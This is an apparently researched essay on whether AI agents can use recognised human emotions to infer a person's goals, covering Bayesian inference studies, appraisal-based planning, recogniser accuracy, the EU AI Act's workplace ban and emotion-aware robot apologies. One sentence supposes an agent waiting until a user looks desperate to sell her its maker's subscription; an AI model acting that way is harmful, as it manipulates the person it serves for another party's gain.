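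The researchers designed each face to fit one combination of what Grace wanted and what she believed. She looked happy if she got the outcome she wanted and unhappy if she didn't, and also somewhat surprised if she had expected something else. The 52 participants in the first experiment could generally tell what she wanted, but they had trouble telling what she had believed, so the surprise in her face evidently did not help them much. They rated the correct combination above all the others in only two of the eight versions of the story.

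In the next experiment, 57 other people also saw how Grace looked while she anticipated the outcome. They rated the correct combination highest in all eight versions. When she looked happy at first and unhappy once she heard the news, they could work out that she had been wrong about which plane John was on.

Wu and colleagues compared these answers with a model based on Bayes' rule, the same rule that an agent can use to infer a goal from a person's edits:

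P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

B and D are the character's belief and desire, A is what she does, and O is the outcome. R₀ is her reaction to the outcome she expects, and R₁ is her reaction to the actual one. ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how plausible the belief and desire were at the start, and each of the others is how likely the character would be to act or react as she did if she had that belief and desire. A term is omitted if it concerns something that did not happen or that nobody saw. For instance, P(A | B, D) is omitted for Grace because she does nothing to cause the crash.

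Separate groups of participants supplied the numbers for the right-hand side. Across all the experiments, the model's predictions correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or above. In the later experiments, the character caused the outcome herself. If her action was unlikely given her beliefs and desires, people failed to work out what she believed, even when they saw both reactions.

Desires seem easier to infer than beliefs, even for young children. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed equally positive or negative from the expected outcome to the actual one, the children could tell what she had wanted but not consistently what she had believed.

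These results are encouraging if the agent only needs to know whether the person wants a table, but less so if it needs to work out how the misunderstanding arose. One flash of annoyance would not reveal her assumption that the agent knows who the readers are. The agent might do better if it saw her look pleased when she heard the draft was ready and dismayed when she opened it, because it could then infer that she had expected something else.

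The experiments also made the task easier than it would be in an office. Participants had two desires and two beliefs to choose from, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the combination the researchers had in mind when they made the face. The close fit with the model shows that people's inferences agree with their own ideas about how emotions work, but not that real people's faces follow those ideas.

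### The same smile in two situations

De Melo's team asked whether people use a partner's expressions to predict whether that partner will cooperate. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

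In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, a computer character with an animated face. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. With some participants, he looked joyful when both had cooperated and regretful when he had defected while they cooperated. With the others, he did the reverse. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first Ethan and 24% with the second. Both versions used the same strategy and the same expressions, so the difference came from which outcomes Ethan showed joy or regret about.

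The second experiment tested whether the face itself was necessary. The researchers asked 926 people online to imagine one round with Ethan and showed them a video of his reaction. Some saw an emotional face. Others saw a neutral face and a written appraisal, which was "I like this outcome" for joy and "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" for regret. Some saw both, and some saw neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate in the next round:

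| Outcome and Ethan's emotion | No emotion shown | Face | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

Text had much the same effect as a face. Joy after exploitation was the exception to the general pattern and made no significant difference, either as text or as a face. De Melo and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people may have assumed Ethan was pleased with himself anyway.

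Three more experiments examined how Ethan's expressions influenced people's decisions. In one, 145 people played the game and said how they thought he regarded each outcome. Their answers statistically accounted for the effect of his expressions on whether they cooperated next, again except when he smiled after exploiting them. In another, which added anger and sadness, 1,256 people inferred the expected appraisals from his face. In the last, 426 people read text instead of seeing his expressions, and their expectations followed a similar pattern.

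A smile might also influence people by making them feel cheerful, without any inference about goals. De Melo's team believe their results rule this out in many cases. This is a little too confident, because their experiments did not measure participants' own emotions, as they recommend future experiments do. The results with text still make their explanation more plausible, since reading the sentence "I like this outcome" seems unlikely to make anyone cheerful.

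All this concerns people reading a machine whose expressions the researchers designed, whereas the agent working on the report has to read a person, who may smile out of politeness or hide her irritation. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how people interpret expressions, not how they produce them. Still, they sensibly advise designers that when a person smiles at something a machine has done, the machine should use the context to work out what she was smiling about rather than simply treat the smile as a reward.

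An observer can also draw inferences from Ethan's moves and expressions together. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* combines the two to estimate a player's social value orientation, which is how much weight he gives to his own payoff and to the other player's. This estimate is useful because it tells the observer what sort of partner he has, but expecting someone to cooperate in the next round falls well short of sharing an intention with him.

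### What emotions can do for partners

Emotions may help partners even when their goals agree. John Michael proposed in 2011 that emotions can act as coordinating factors in joint action, and he restates the idea in *What Are Shared Emotions (for)?* (2016). When one partner expresses an emotion, the other learns how she evaluates the situation. If she is frustrated, for example, she may need support, or the plan may not be working. The partners can then align their views of the situation and adjust the plan.

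Emotions might also make a partner easier to predict and monitor. Lowe, Almér and colleagues argue in *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* (2016) that accounts of joint action have neglected "shared value states", or partners' representations of how good or bad an outcome will be. If one of two people carrying a table looks confident about the next step, the other can spend less effort watching that person's feet.

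Lowe and colleagues base their proposed mechanism on experiments with animals. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck left after a red light and right after a green light. The correct peck brings food every time after red, but only half the time after green. The pigeon comes to expect more food after red, and this expectation can prompt it to peck left. If a blue light then comes to signal that food is certain, the theory predicts that the pigeon will peck left when it sees blue, although it has never been rewarded for doing so. The researchers suggest that people could do something similar by watching each other. If I can see from my partner's face what kind of outcome to expect from an unfamiliar event, I can respond as I already do to outcomes of that kind.

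An agent might have learned to offer a shorter alternative whenever it expects a complaint. If the person looks apprehensive about a new kind of chart, the agent could make the same offer without any experience of such charts. This shortcut is a hypothesis with a computational model, but its proposers had not tested it in joint action. It also gives the agent less information than appraisal does, because a value state represents whether an outcome is likely to be good or bad, but not which goal makes it so.

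Sharing emotions may also motivate people to start working together and to continue (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017, *Joint Action*). Salmela and Nagatsu, whose account Michael compares with his own, think shared emotions can bind a group together and stabilise its cooperation. For example, two colleagues who are both excited about a report may forgive each other a missed deadline. This benefit is the hardest to get from recognising emotion alone, because it comes from both colleagues being excited.

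There is less evidence for these functions than one might expect. Bieńkiewicz, Smykovskyi and colleagues (2021) found in *Bridging the gap between emotion and joint action* that researchers mostly study the two subjects separately. They reviewed models of how people synchronise their movements, and none took account of the emotional qualities of acting together.

### Recognising an emotion and sharing it

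On Michael's minimal account, two individuals share an emotion if one expresses it and the other perceives the expression. He is interested mainly in cases where this helps them coordinate. On this account, an agent that detects the person's annoyance and removes the table shares her annoyance, whether or not it feels anything.

Other accounts of shared emotion set stricter conditions. Salmela and Nagatsu require both partners to have the same type of emotion, with a similar object and a similar experience, and to be aware of this together. Zahavi and Rochat, whom Michael also discusses, require experiences that the partners can have only because of their relation to each other. They object that it makes little sense for me to claim that I share your emotion but deny that you share mine. Michael replies that the term "shared emotion" covers several phenomena, and that researchers should say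 which one they are trying to explain.

That is a fair reply to a dispute about a word, but with agents it seems better to say that the machine has recognised an emotion, because recognition does not require the two to share a goal. A car dealer can correctly infer from a customer's expression that she wants a convertible, and then use this to hold out for a higher price. Similarly, an agent whose goal was to make a person dependent on its maker's data service could wait until she looked desperate before offering a subscription.

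### Appraising events against a shared plan

Some researchers have tried to build appraisal into an agent's planning. Shayganfar, Rich and Sidner (2016), in *An Overview of Affective Motivational Collaboration Theory*, combine it with SharedPlans, the model in which partners start with an incomplete plan and fill it in together. Their example is a robot and an astronaut who are installing solar panels when her measuring tool stops working. The robot deals with the problem as follows:

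1. It has a hierarchy of tasks, each with conditions for starting and a condition that shows whether the task has succeeded. The fault in the tool means that the current task fails its condition, so the robot registers an impasse.
2. It appraises this event by its relevance, desirability, expectedness and controllability. Here the event is relevant, undesirable and unexpected, but the robot can do something about it.
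3. The astronaut expresses worry. The robot uses reverse appraisal to infer that the event is undesirable from her point of view as well, and updates its model of her.
4. It forms a new motive. Until now it was trying to hold the panel, and now it wants to acknowledge her worry.
5. It acknowledges the worry, turns its attention from the blocked goal to one they can still pursue, and chooses an action for that goal.

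The theory lets the robot keep its own appraisal separate from the astronaut's, though in the example they agree, since neither wants a broken tool. An agent that thinks the report is for the auditors would appraise a restored table as progress, then find that the person regards it as a setback. This mismatch is a clue that they have different plans. But in the example, the robot and the astronaut already agree that they are installing panels, so the robot only has to decide what to do next. An agent that assumed it already agreed with the person about the report's purpose might politely acknowledge the person's annoyance and keep writing for the auditors.

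Shayganfar, Rich and Sidner, in *Expectedness in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give an algorithm for one of the four appraisals. It first identifies the task to which an event contributes. A task is "live" if the partners have finished everything that must come before it and have met its other starting conditions. The algorithm then sorts the event into one of four grades:

- *Most expected*: the task is live, and either it is the one the partners were already working on or they have just finished the previous one.
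- *Expected*: the task is live, but the partners have left another unfinished to turn to it.
- *Unexpected*: the task is in the plan but not yet live.
- *Most unexpected*: the task is neither live nor part of the plan.

Suppose the plan is to finish the tables, write the summary and send out the report. Once the tables were done, starting the summary would be the person's most expected action. Sending out the report while the tables were still unfinished would be unexpected, and starting to design a poster would be the most unexpected.

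To test the algorithm, Shayganfar and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded those who failed check questions or answered in under two minutes. Participants imagined making a peanut butter sandwich and an egg sandwich with a friend called Mary, and judged how expected various events would be. Their answers matched the algorithm's 78.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

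This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm captures what people mean by "expected" in a simple plan, although a rule can beat guessing without being very good. The study involved no robot and no displays of emotion, so it did not test whether appraisal makes an agent a better partner.

### What one annoyed reaction is worth

The agent has seen the person delete a section of the report and estimates a 0.75 probability that she wants the board version. It then restores one table from that section because a later paragraph refers to it, and she is annoyed. Suppose the probability that she would be annoyed is 0.7 if she wants the board version, because every extra table is a nuisance there, and 0.2 if she wants the auditors' version.

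| Goal | Before | Probability of annoyance | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board version | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.91 |
| Auditors' version | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.575, and 0.525 / 0.575 is about 0.91, so one reaction has removed well over half of the agent's remaining doubt.

This assumes that the agent can tell for certain that she is annoyed. Ong and colleagues point out that many models make this assumption, including those of Wu's and de Melo's teams. Suppose instead that the agent has a recogniser that detects annoyance 70% of the time when she is annoyed, and falsely reports it 30% of the time when she isn't. The probability of a detection is then:

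- 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she wants the board version
- 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 if she wants the auditors' version

The agent should now give the board version a probability of (0.75 × 0.58) / (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.38), which is about 0.82. The detection is still useful evidence, but false alarms have weakened it considerably. If she wanted the auditors' version, most detections would be false alarms, which account for 0.24 of the 0.38.

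The recogniser can also mislead the agent by missing an emotion. If the person is annoyed and the recogniser reports nothing, the same calculation lowers the probability of the board version from 0.75 to about 0.67.

Even a perfect recogniser would not help if the annoyance had nothing to do with the table. Perhaps the software took half a minute to open the file, and she would be annoyed with probability 0.8 whichever version she wanted. The probability that she wants the board version then stays at 0.75, but an agent that didn't know about the delay would wrongly raise it to 0.91.

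A less obvious difficulty is that people dislike having their edits undone. The 0.2 probability of annoyance has to apply to someone who wants the auditors' version, has just deleted a section, and sees part of it come back. She might well be annoyed whatever she thinks of the table. If that probability is 0.5 instead, even perfectly recognised annoyance raises the probability of the board version only to 0.81. The agent's conclusion depends heavily on these probabilities, which nobody has measured for this person.

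### Can partners do without it?

Recognising emotion can help an agent build a shared intention with a person, but does not seem necessary. None of Bratman's five building blocks includes emotion. In Ethan's case, written appraisals changed people's expectations about as much as his facial expressions did. An agent learns more from a person writing "too long for the board" than from a frown.

People can also coordinate closely without seeing each other's faces. In *Impact of emotion-laden acoustic stimuli on group synchronisation performance* (Bieńkiewicz, Janaqi and colleagues, 2023), 15 groups of four people moved their fingers back and forth in unison. They could see only coloured circles that followed everyone's movements, and each person heard pleasant, neutral or unpleasant sounds through headphones. The groups' median synchrony score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Synchrony fell slightly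 when three of the four had heard something unpleasant. The experiment studied emotions people felt rather than emotions they recognised, and moving in time requires much less than planning a report. Still, the result fits with Vesper and colleagues, who list understanding emotion as only one of twelve mechanisms that support joint action.

The best argument for giving an agent this ability is that emotions can reveal a problem before anyone puts it into words. An agent that could only read her messages might not get a clue until Thursday, but her annoyance at the table gives it a reason to ask now. Even at 0.82, asking who will read the report makes more sense than silently switching to the short version. If she was only annoyed with the software, the question takes her only a few seconds to answer.

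When the agent asks who the report is for and she answers, the intended readers also become part of their common ground, and both can plan around them. Detecting her annoyance cannot do this alone. Suppose the agent notices it, correctly infers that the report is for the board and shortens the report without explaining why. She still doesn't know that the agent had assumed the report was for the auditors, so she can't check the other sections for the same mistake.

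## How reliably can machines recognise emotion, and where may they?

An agent has to notice that a person is annoyed before it can learn from her annoyance, and mistakes in recognising it can mislead the agent about her goal. In the European Union, where she is also matters, because the law forbids her employer to use AI to read her emotions from her face at work.

### Labels and descriptions

Emotion recognisers differ in their inputs and outputs. According to *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), those in robots that work with people can use speech or physiological signals, but more commonly use the face.

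A face classifier finds the face in an image, ignores the rest, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as happy, sad, angry, neutral, surprised, afraid and disgusted. It learns from a large collection of labelled faces. Venkatesan and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, reported an average accuracy of 94% with a classifier called DeepFace. But such systems do worse on the subtle expressions people make while working. Their training images often show actors, who tend to exaggerate, and people at work also move their faces when they talk or think hard.

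A vision-language model takes in images or video and a written instruction, and produces text. It can process the whole scene, including the person's hands, the task and what a robot has just done. Its output might be "She is concentrating on gluing two pieces of wood."

For an agent inferring a person's goal, a label is easier to use in Bayes' rule than a free description, because a designer can count how often the classifier outputs "angry" when people are angry and when they aren't. Such counts are much harder to produce for descriptions. But a description can include what the emotion is about, whereas the agent can't tell from the label "angry" whether she is angry about the restored table or the slow software.

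### Can a face reveal an emotion?

A scowl reveals anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who scowl are usually angry (specificity). *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) challenged the common assumption that facial movements map onto emotions in this way. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), mentions companies that track job applicants' faces during interviews. Barrett and colleagues say that such software may detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning. A recogniser could therefore measure the person's frown perfectly without detecting whether she was annoyed.

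Even professional actors do not make one standard face for each emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Annoyance, which the agent is looking for, is not among the three. However, the photographs were posed, and an actor may look for an unusual way to play a scene.

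People also seem to learn from their culture how to read faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same facial movements. If people do learn this from their culture, a classifier trained on one population's labels may have learned that population's way of reading faces.

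Faces still carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, used 45,231 videos of people's reactions to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is compatible with much of the objection, because a single frown can be weak evidence of what one person feels even when a pattern holds across tens of thousands of videos.

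The usual reply to Barrett and colleagues is that observers rarely see a face on its own. In the study of actors, people's judgements of the photographs varied when they also read the scenarios. If a frown fits both anger and concentration, the situation can help decide between them. Someone is probably concentrating if they frown at a fiddly glue joint, but probably not if they frown at a robot that has stopped out of reach.

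This reply seems right, but it creates a difficulty when partners may have different goals, because the agent's understanding of the situation includes its assumption about the goal. If it wrongly assumes the report is for the auditors, it expects the person to study the restored table closely, so it may take her frown for concentration. It would then miss the annoyance that should have revealed its mistake. A face classifier with no information about the report would not make this particular error.

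### Thirty-six handovers

Hong and colleagues tested whether an emotion recogniser agrees better with human observers when it sees the task. They used videos of a robot helping people build and paint a wooden bird feeder by fetching what they needed and taking away what they had finished with. The researchers chose 36 clips of handovers, balanced by the person's gender, the stage of the work and how well the handover went. They asked 60 people online to watch three clips each and describe the person's emotions in a sentence or two.

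They compared these descriptions with the output of two kinds of recogniser. One combined DeepFace with an object detector and produced lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". The other was a vision-language model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote its own descriptions.

To score the match, the researchers used a language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity to the human descriptions was 0.771 for the classifier's lists, 0.860 for Gemini Flash and 0.852 for Gemini Pro. Both Gemini models scored significantly higher than the classifier, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

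This comparison favours a system that writes sentences, because the observers wrote sentences too. The researchers therefore ran a control in which Gemini Flash had to answer in the classifier's format, with one of seven emotion labels and up to four objects. They also scored the labels and the objects separately:

| Recogniser | Whole output | Emotion label only | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
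| Face classifier and object detector | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same format | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, free description | 0.860 | – | – |

On emotion labels alone, Gemini's small advantage over DeepFace was not statistically significant (p = 0.180), but its advantage in naming objects was. The original gap between Gemini Flash and the classifier was 0.089, and it shrank by 0.050 when Gemini had to use the classifier's format.

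A similarity of 0.77 is also weak evidence that a system has recognised an emotion. The object detector's output contains no emotion, yet it matched the descriptions of emotion as well as the classifier's whole output did. DeepFace's label scored higher alone than with the objects added. The scores of 0.771 and 0.860 therefore cannot be read as rates of correct answers.

Gemini may still be better than DeepFace at recognising emotion, since the control used only 36 clips and could have missed a modest difference. The list of labels also had no word for concentration, which observers often saw in these clips. Gemini might have recognised that someone was concentrating and still have had to label her neutral. Using information about the situation may not help a recogniser much unless its labels include one such as "focused".

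Hong and colleagues also scored how positive or negative each text was, and compared each recogniser's scores with the observers'. The classifier's output was on average 0.432 more negative than the observers' descriptions. The researchers conclude that it often gave a negative reading of people whom observers had described as, for instance, focused or content. An agent that made this error might keep apologising to someone who was only thinking.

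The Gemini models erred in the other direction, with average differences of +0.583 for Flash and +0.464 for Pro. Hong and colleagues treat this as better alignment, since the observers' descriptions were generally neutral to positive. That is hard to accept, because a perfect match would give a difference of zero and both models were further from zero than the classifier. Part of the gap may come from wording, because a full sentence can include several positive adjectives. But in the one example the paper gives of a bad handover, an observer saw concentration with some concern and slight anxiety, and both Gemini models reported only the concentration. For an agent meant to learn from a person's annoyance, a recogniser that overstates how content people are may be no better than the classifier.

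### What observers see and what people feel

All these scores measure agreement with people who watched a video, and those viewers can be wrong about what the people in it felt. If the person smiles at the restored table only to be polite, an observer and a vision-language model may agree that she is pleased when she isn't.

In their second study, Hong and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions of people on video with those people's own reports of what they felt. Forty participants each filled bags with candy that a service robot brought them. In two of the three rounds, the researchers programmed the robot to stop too far away, to provoke surprise or frustration. After every delivery, participants wrote a sentence or two about what they were feeling. In one of the rounds, the robot used Gemini's description to adapt an apology. Across 317 usable videos, the average similarity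 between Gemini's descriptions and the participants' own was 0.693.

That is well below the 0.860 from the first study, and even below the score the object detector achieved against observers by naming things in the room. Hong and colleagues think this is most likely because Gemini has access only to what an onlooker can see, not to the person's inner state.

They are probably right, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks were different, and people may use different words for their own feelings than for a stranger's. Participants also wrote their reports after the handover, when they might have remembered or explained their first reaction differently. The paper gives no score for human observers of the same videos, so we don't know whether a colleague in the room would have done better than Gemini.

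### GPT-4o against individuals and crowds

On some standard tests, a model can beat most people. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two versions of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. The original has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes, and the test-taker chooses which of four words best describes each person's mental state. The newer version has 37 colour photographs of a more diverse group of people. They ran the model 100 times on each version and compared its results with existing results from 17,680 people on the original and 9,295 on the newer one.

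They also formed crowds of between 5 and 90 members, in which the most popular answer won. Some consisted of people, some of separate runs of GPT-4o, and some of both in a ratio of ten to one. The crowd figures below are estimates from a statistical model:

| Proportion correct | Original test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, average | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Single runs of GPT-4o, average | 0.90 | 0.83 |
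| Crowds of people | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Crowds of GPT-4o runs | 0.959 | 0.924 |
| Mixed crowds | 0.999 | 0.971 |

GPT-4o's advantage over individuals held from the weakest performers to the strongest, although it shrank towards the top. But larger crowds of people did much better than smaller ones, while crowds of GPT-4o runs barely improved as they grew. Akben and colleagues explain that people make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, whereas separate runs of one model make the same mistakes. An agent that was unsure about a frown would therefore learn little from running the same recogniser again.

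GPT-4o can do well from a pair of eyes even if Barrett and colleagues are right about faces, because an answer counts as correct when it matches the test's answer key. Akben and colleagues had no reports from the people in the photographs. The model may have learned how people conventionally interpret eyes, which is different from knowing what someone feels. It may also have seen items from the original test during training. Akben and colleagues think this is unlikely for the newer version of the test, which had limited distribution and appeared after the model's training data ended.

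The tests are also much easier than the agent's task in some respects, because they use still photographs and offer only four possible answers. Akben and colleagues warn that their results concern standardised, static images, and they expect GPT-4o and human experts to differ more in natural settings.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are no longer among the strongest models, and their successors may well score higher on these tests. But higher scores, measured against answer keys or observers' judgements, would not show how well a model recognises what people feel. To find that out, researchers would have to keep comparing its answers with people's own reports, which can also be mistaken or dishonest.

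### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the prohibition, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

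The ban has two justifications. The first is doubt about the science. The Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, mention serious concerns about the basis of these systems, including their limited reliability and lack of specificity. In a footnote on such doubts, the European Commission cites an article about the review by Barrett and colleagues. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be observing. A more accurate recogniser would weaken only the first justification.

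The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and to cover contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, though Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. In education, a school may not use AI to infer whether students are interested, or require them to use a language app that reads their emotions. The prohibition does not apply when students choose to use the same app outside an educational institution.

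One of the Commission's examples is a system that monitors a team's emotional tone by analysing voices and images from video calls. The Commission considers it prohibited, even though such a system would typically serve to increase social awareness and prevent conflict. A factory robot that filmed a worker's reaction to its mistake and inferred that she was frustrated would probably fall under the ban as well.

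### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission wants both exceptions read narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, for example, but not to look for signs of burnout or depression in staff. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer may not measure workers' stress in general, but may do so when stress would put a worker in specific danger, for instance while handling dangerous chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the results to judge the worker's performance.

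The definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system may warn a driver that he is getting tired.

The Commission also allows emotion recognition for training. A call centre may use it to help an employee practise, provided that the results do not reach the people responsible for HR and do not affect her employment. Given what the Commission says about video calls, an employer would be taking a risk by relying on this training example to justify emotion recognition in ordinary work, even if an agent shared its observations only with the person it worked with.

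### Why the ban leaves out text

The European Commission interprets the ban as applying only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice, posture, heartbeat or way of typing. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on such systems.

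Inferring emotion from written text therefore falls outside the ban. An agent in a European office is allowed to infer that something is wrong with the draft because a person's messages have become curt, but not because of how she strikes the keys. If she speaks to the agent, her tone of voice counts as biometric data, while a transcript of her words would presumably count as text.

The Commission also distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion from it. Software may detect that a person is smiling, but if it infers that she is happy, it is recognising emotion. An agent might simply ask "Who will read this?" whenever she frowns, without classifying her emotion. A court might still decide that the inference was built into the agent, because its designer presumably chose frowns as a possible sign of annoyance.

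The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies several other uncertainties, including whether the ban covers a system that can infer emotions but whose main purpose is something else, such as transcribing meetings. A general vision-language model raises a similar question, though an employer who gave it webcam footage and asked how an employee felt would clearly be using it to infer emotions.

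It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both. On that reading, an agent used at work may not infer a person's intentions from her face or gestures, even if it infers nothing about her feelings. It may still infer her intentions from her edits, as long as it doesn't analyse how she types.

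The meaning of "biometric data" is also disputed. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data count as biometric only if they make it possible to identify the individual. The Commission uses the Act's own definition, which omits this condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum points to a recital under which the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's definition, the ban would not cover a system that could read emotions but not identify anyone.

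Where the ban does not apply, the Act classifies emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk, which brings further requirements, and data protection law still applies. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. Member states may also adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

Neither justification for the ban supports the distinction between biometric data and text very well. An employer has as much power over an employee when software analyses her messages as when it analyses her face, and the Act's criticism of emotion recognition gives no reason to think that moods are easy to infer from a curt email. But a person can usually choose her words more carefully than her expression, so she has more control over what the agent can infer from text.

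## Does recognising emotion improve joint work?

An agent that can tell when a person is annoyed still has to respond usefully, perhaps by apologising, asking a question or changing its plan. Researchers who test such agents often report that people had a better experience with them, but a better experience can mean several things, most of which don't require a shared goal.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the agent working on the board report notices the person's annoyance at the restored table and responds to it. This could affect four things:

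- *Liking*: she may find the agent more pleasant to work with.
- *Trust*: she may rely on it more, for instance by checking less of its work.
- *Speed*: they may finish sooner.
- *A shared goal*: they may both end up working on the board version, with sub-plans that mesh.

A person may like an agent more, trust it more and finish sooner with it without the two sharing a goal. If the agent apologises gracefully for the table but keeps writing for the auditors, she may like it better although they still have different goals. They might also finish early, with the wrong report. More trust could even do harm, because she might stop reading the sections where she would have noticed the mistake. An agent that asked her several blunt questions on Monday might be less pleasant and take ten minutes of her time, but they would then be working on the same report.

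The claim that recognising emotion helps an agent share an intention is mainly about the shared goal. Liking and trust matter indirectly, since a person who strongly dislikes an agent will probably tell it less.

### An apology to suit the face

In their study of 40 people filling bags with candy, Hong and colleagues also tested whether people preferred a robot that adapted its apology to their emotions. In the two rounds where the robot stopped too far away, it tried again and apologised. In one, it always said, "Apologies for the delay; here are your items." In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the emotions in a short video of the participant's reaction, then rewrote the apology to suit that description. Half the participants heard the scripted apology first, and half heard the adapted one first.

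The robot apologised "sincerely" for a "significant delay" to someone with crossed arms and a slight frown, and thanked them for their patience. It began with "What a wonderful laugh!" when speaking to someone who was laughing.

The results look different for each outcome:

| Outcome | Adapted apology compared with the scripted one |
|---|---|
| Liking | 31 of 40 people preferred it, but ratings of the robot's likeability did not differ significantly |
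| Trust | No clear difference |
| Speed | Not measured |
| Shared goal | Not measured |

The two apologies also did not differ significantly in how fluent the collaboration felt, how strong the working alliance seemed, or how intelligent or safe the robot appeared. Hong and colleagues write that emotion-aware behaviour improves likeability, but only the stated preference supports this. The interviewers asked people to choose between "the emotion-aware apology or the non-emotion-aware one", wording that makes the first answer sound better.

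Trust depended on whether the robot did its job. When it failed, trust probably fell by between almost nothing and 0.6 points on a five-point scale compared with the successful round, whichever apology people heard. One participant said the robot "wasn't totally trustworthy because it failed twice". Reliability had a much larger effect in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, where 32 people rated their trust in a robot that had to loosen rusty screws. The average rating was 6.0 after they had seen it succeed every time and 2.69 after they had seen it fail every time.

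Recognition may not explain even the preference for the adapted apology. If it did, we would expect people to like the apology more when Gemini had described their feelings well. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and people's own reports averaged 0.697 among those who preferred the adapted apology and 0.678 among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.300). This is a weak test, because the smaller group had only nine people. But Hong and colleagues also say that most participants found the apology sincere even when the robot had misread them.

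People may simply have liked a longer and more effusive apology. Giving some participants an apology adapted to somebody else's face would have tested this. If they had liked it just as much, recognition would have contributed nothing. A few participants, particularly those with experience of robotics, were unconvinced by the apologies, and one called the repeated apology "very disrespectful".

Recognising emotion also could not have improved agreement on the goal in this experiment, because the participant and the robot were filling the same bags from the start. The robot brought the same candy whatever emotion it detected and changed only what it said.

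### Rewarding a model for affect

*CollabBench* (2026) reports a small study in which training for affect, the emotional side of working together, improved people's ratings without an obvious loss of speed. Fifteen people played a household game with an agent called Bob, finding objects and putting them where they belong. Each person played with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The first had no extra training, the second had learned from a reward for efficiency, and the third had learned from rewards for both efficiency and affect.

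Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the version with the affective reward higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the efficiency-only version as efficient but cold. So the affective reward seems to have made people like and trust the agent more, while the training as a whole improved speed.

Whether the agent had learned to recognise emotion is harder to say. At each step of the game, the affective reward is the sum of three parts:

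R_affect = R_format + R_message + R_judge

R_format is 1 if the agent's output is correctly formatted and contains a possible action. R_message is 1 if the action is to send a message. R_judge is a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent has been, assigned by another language model that is given the simulated partner's personality.

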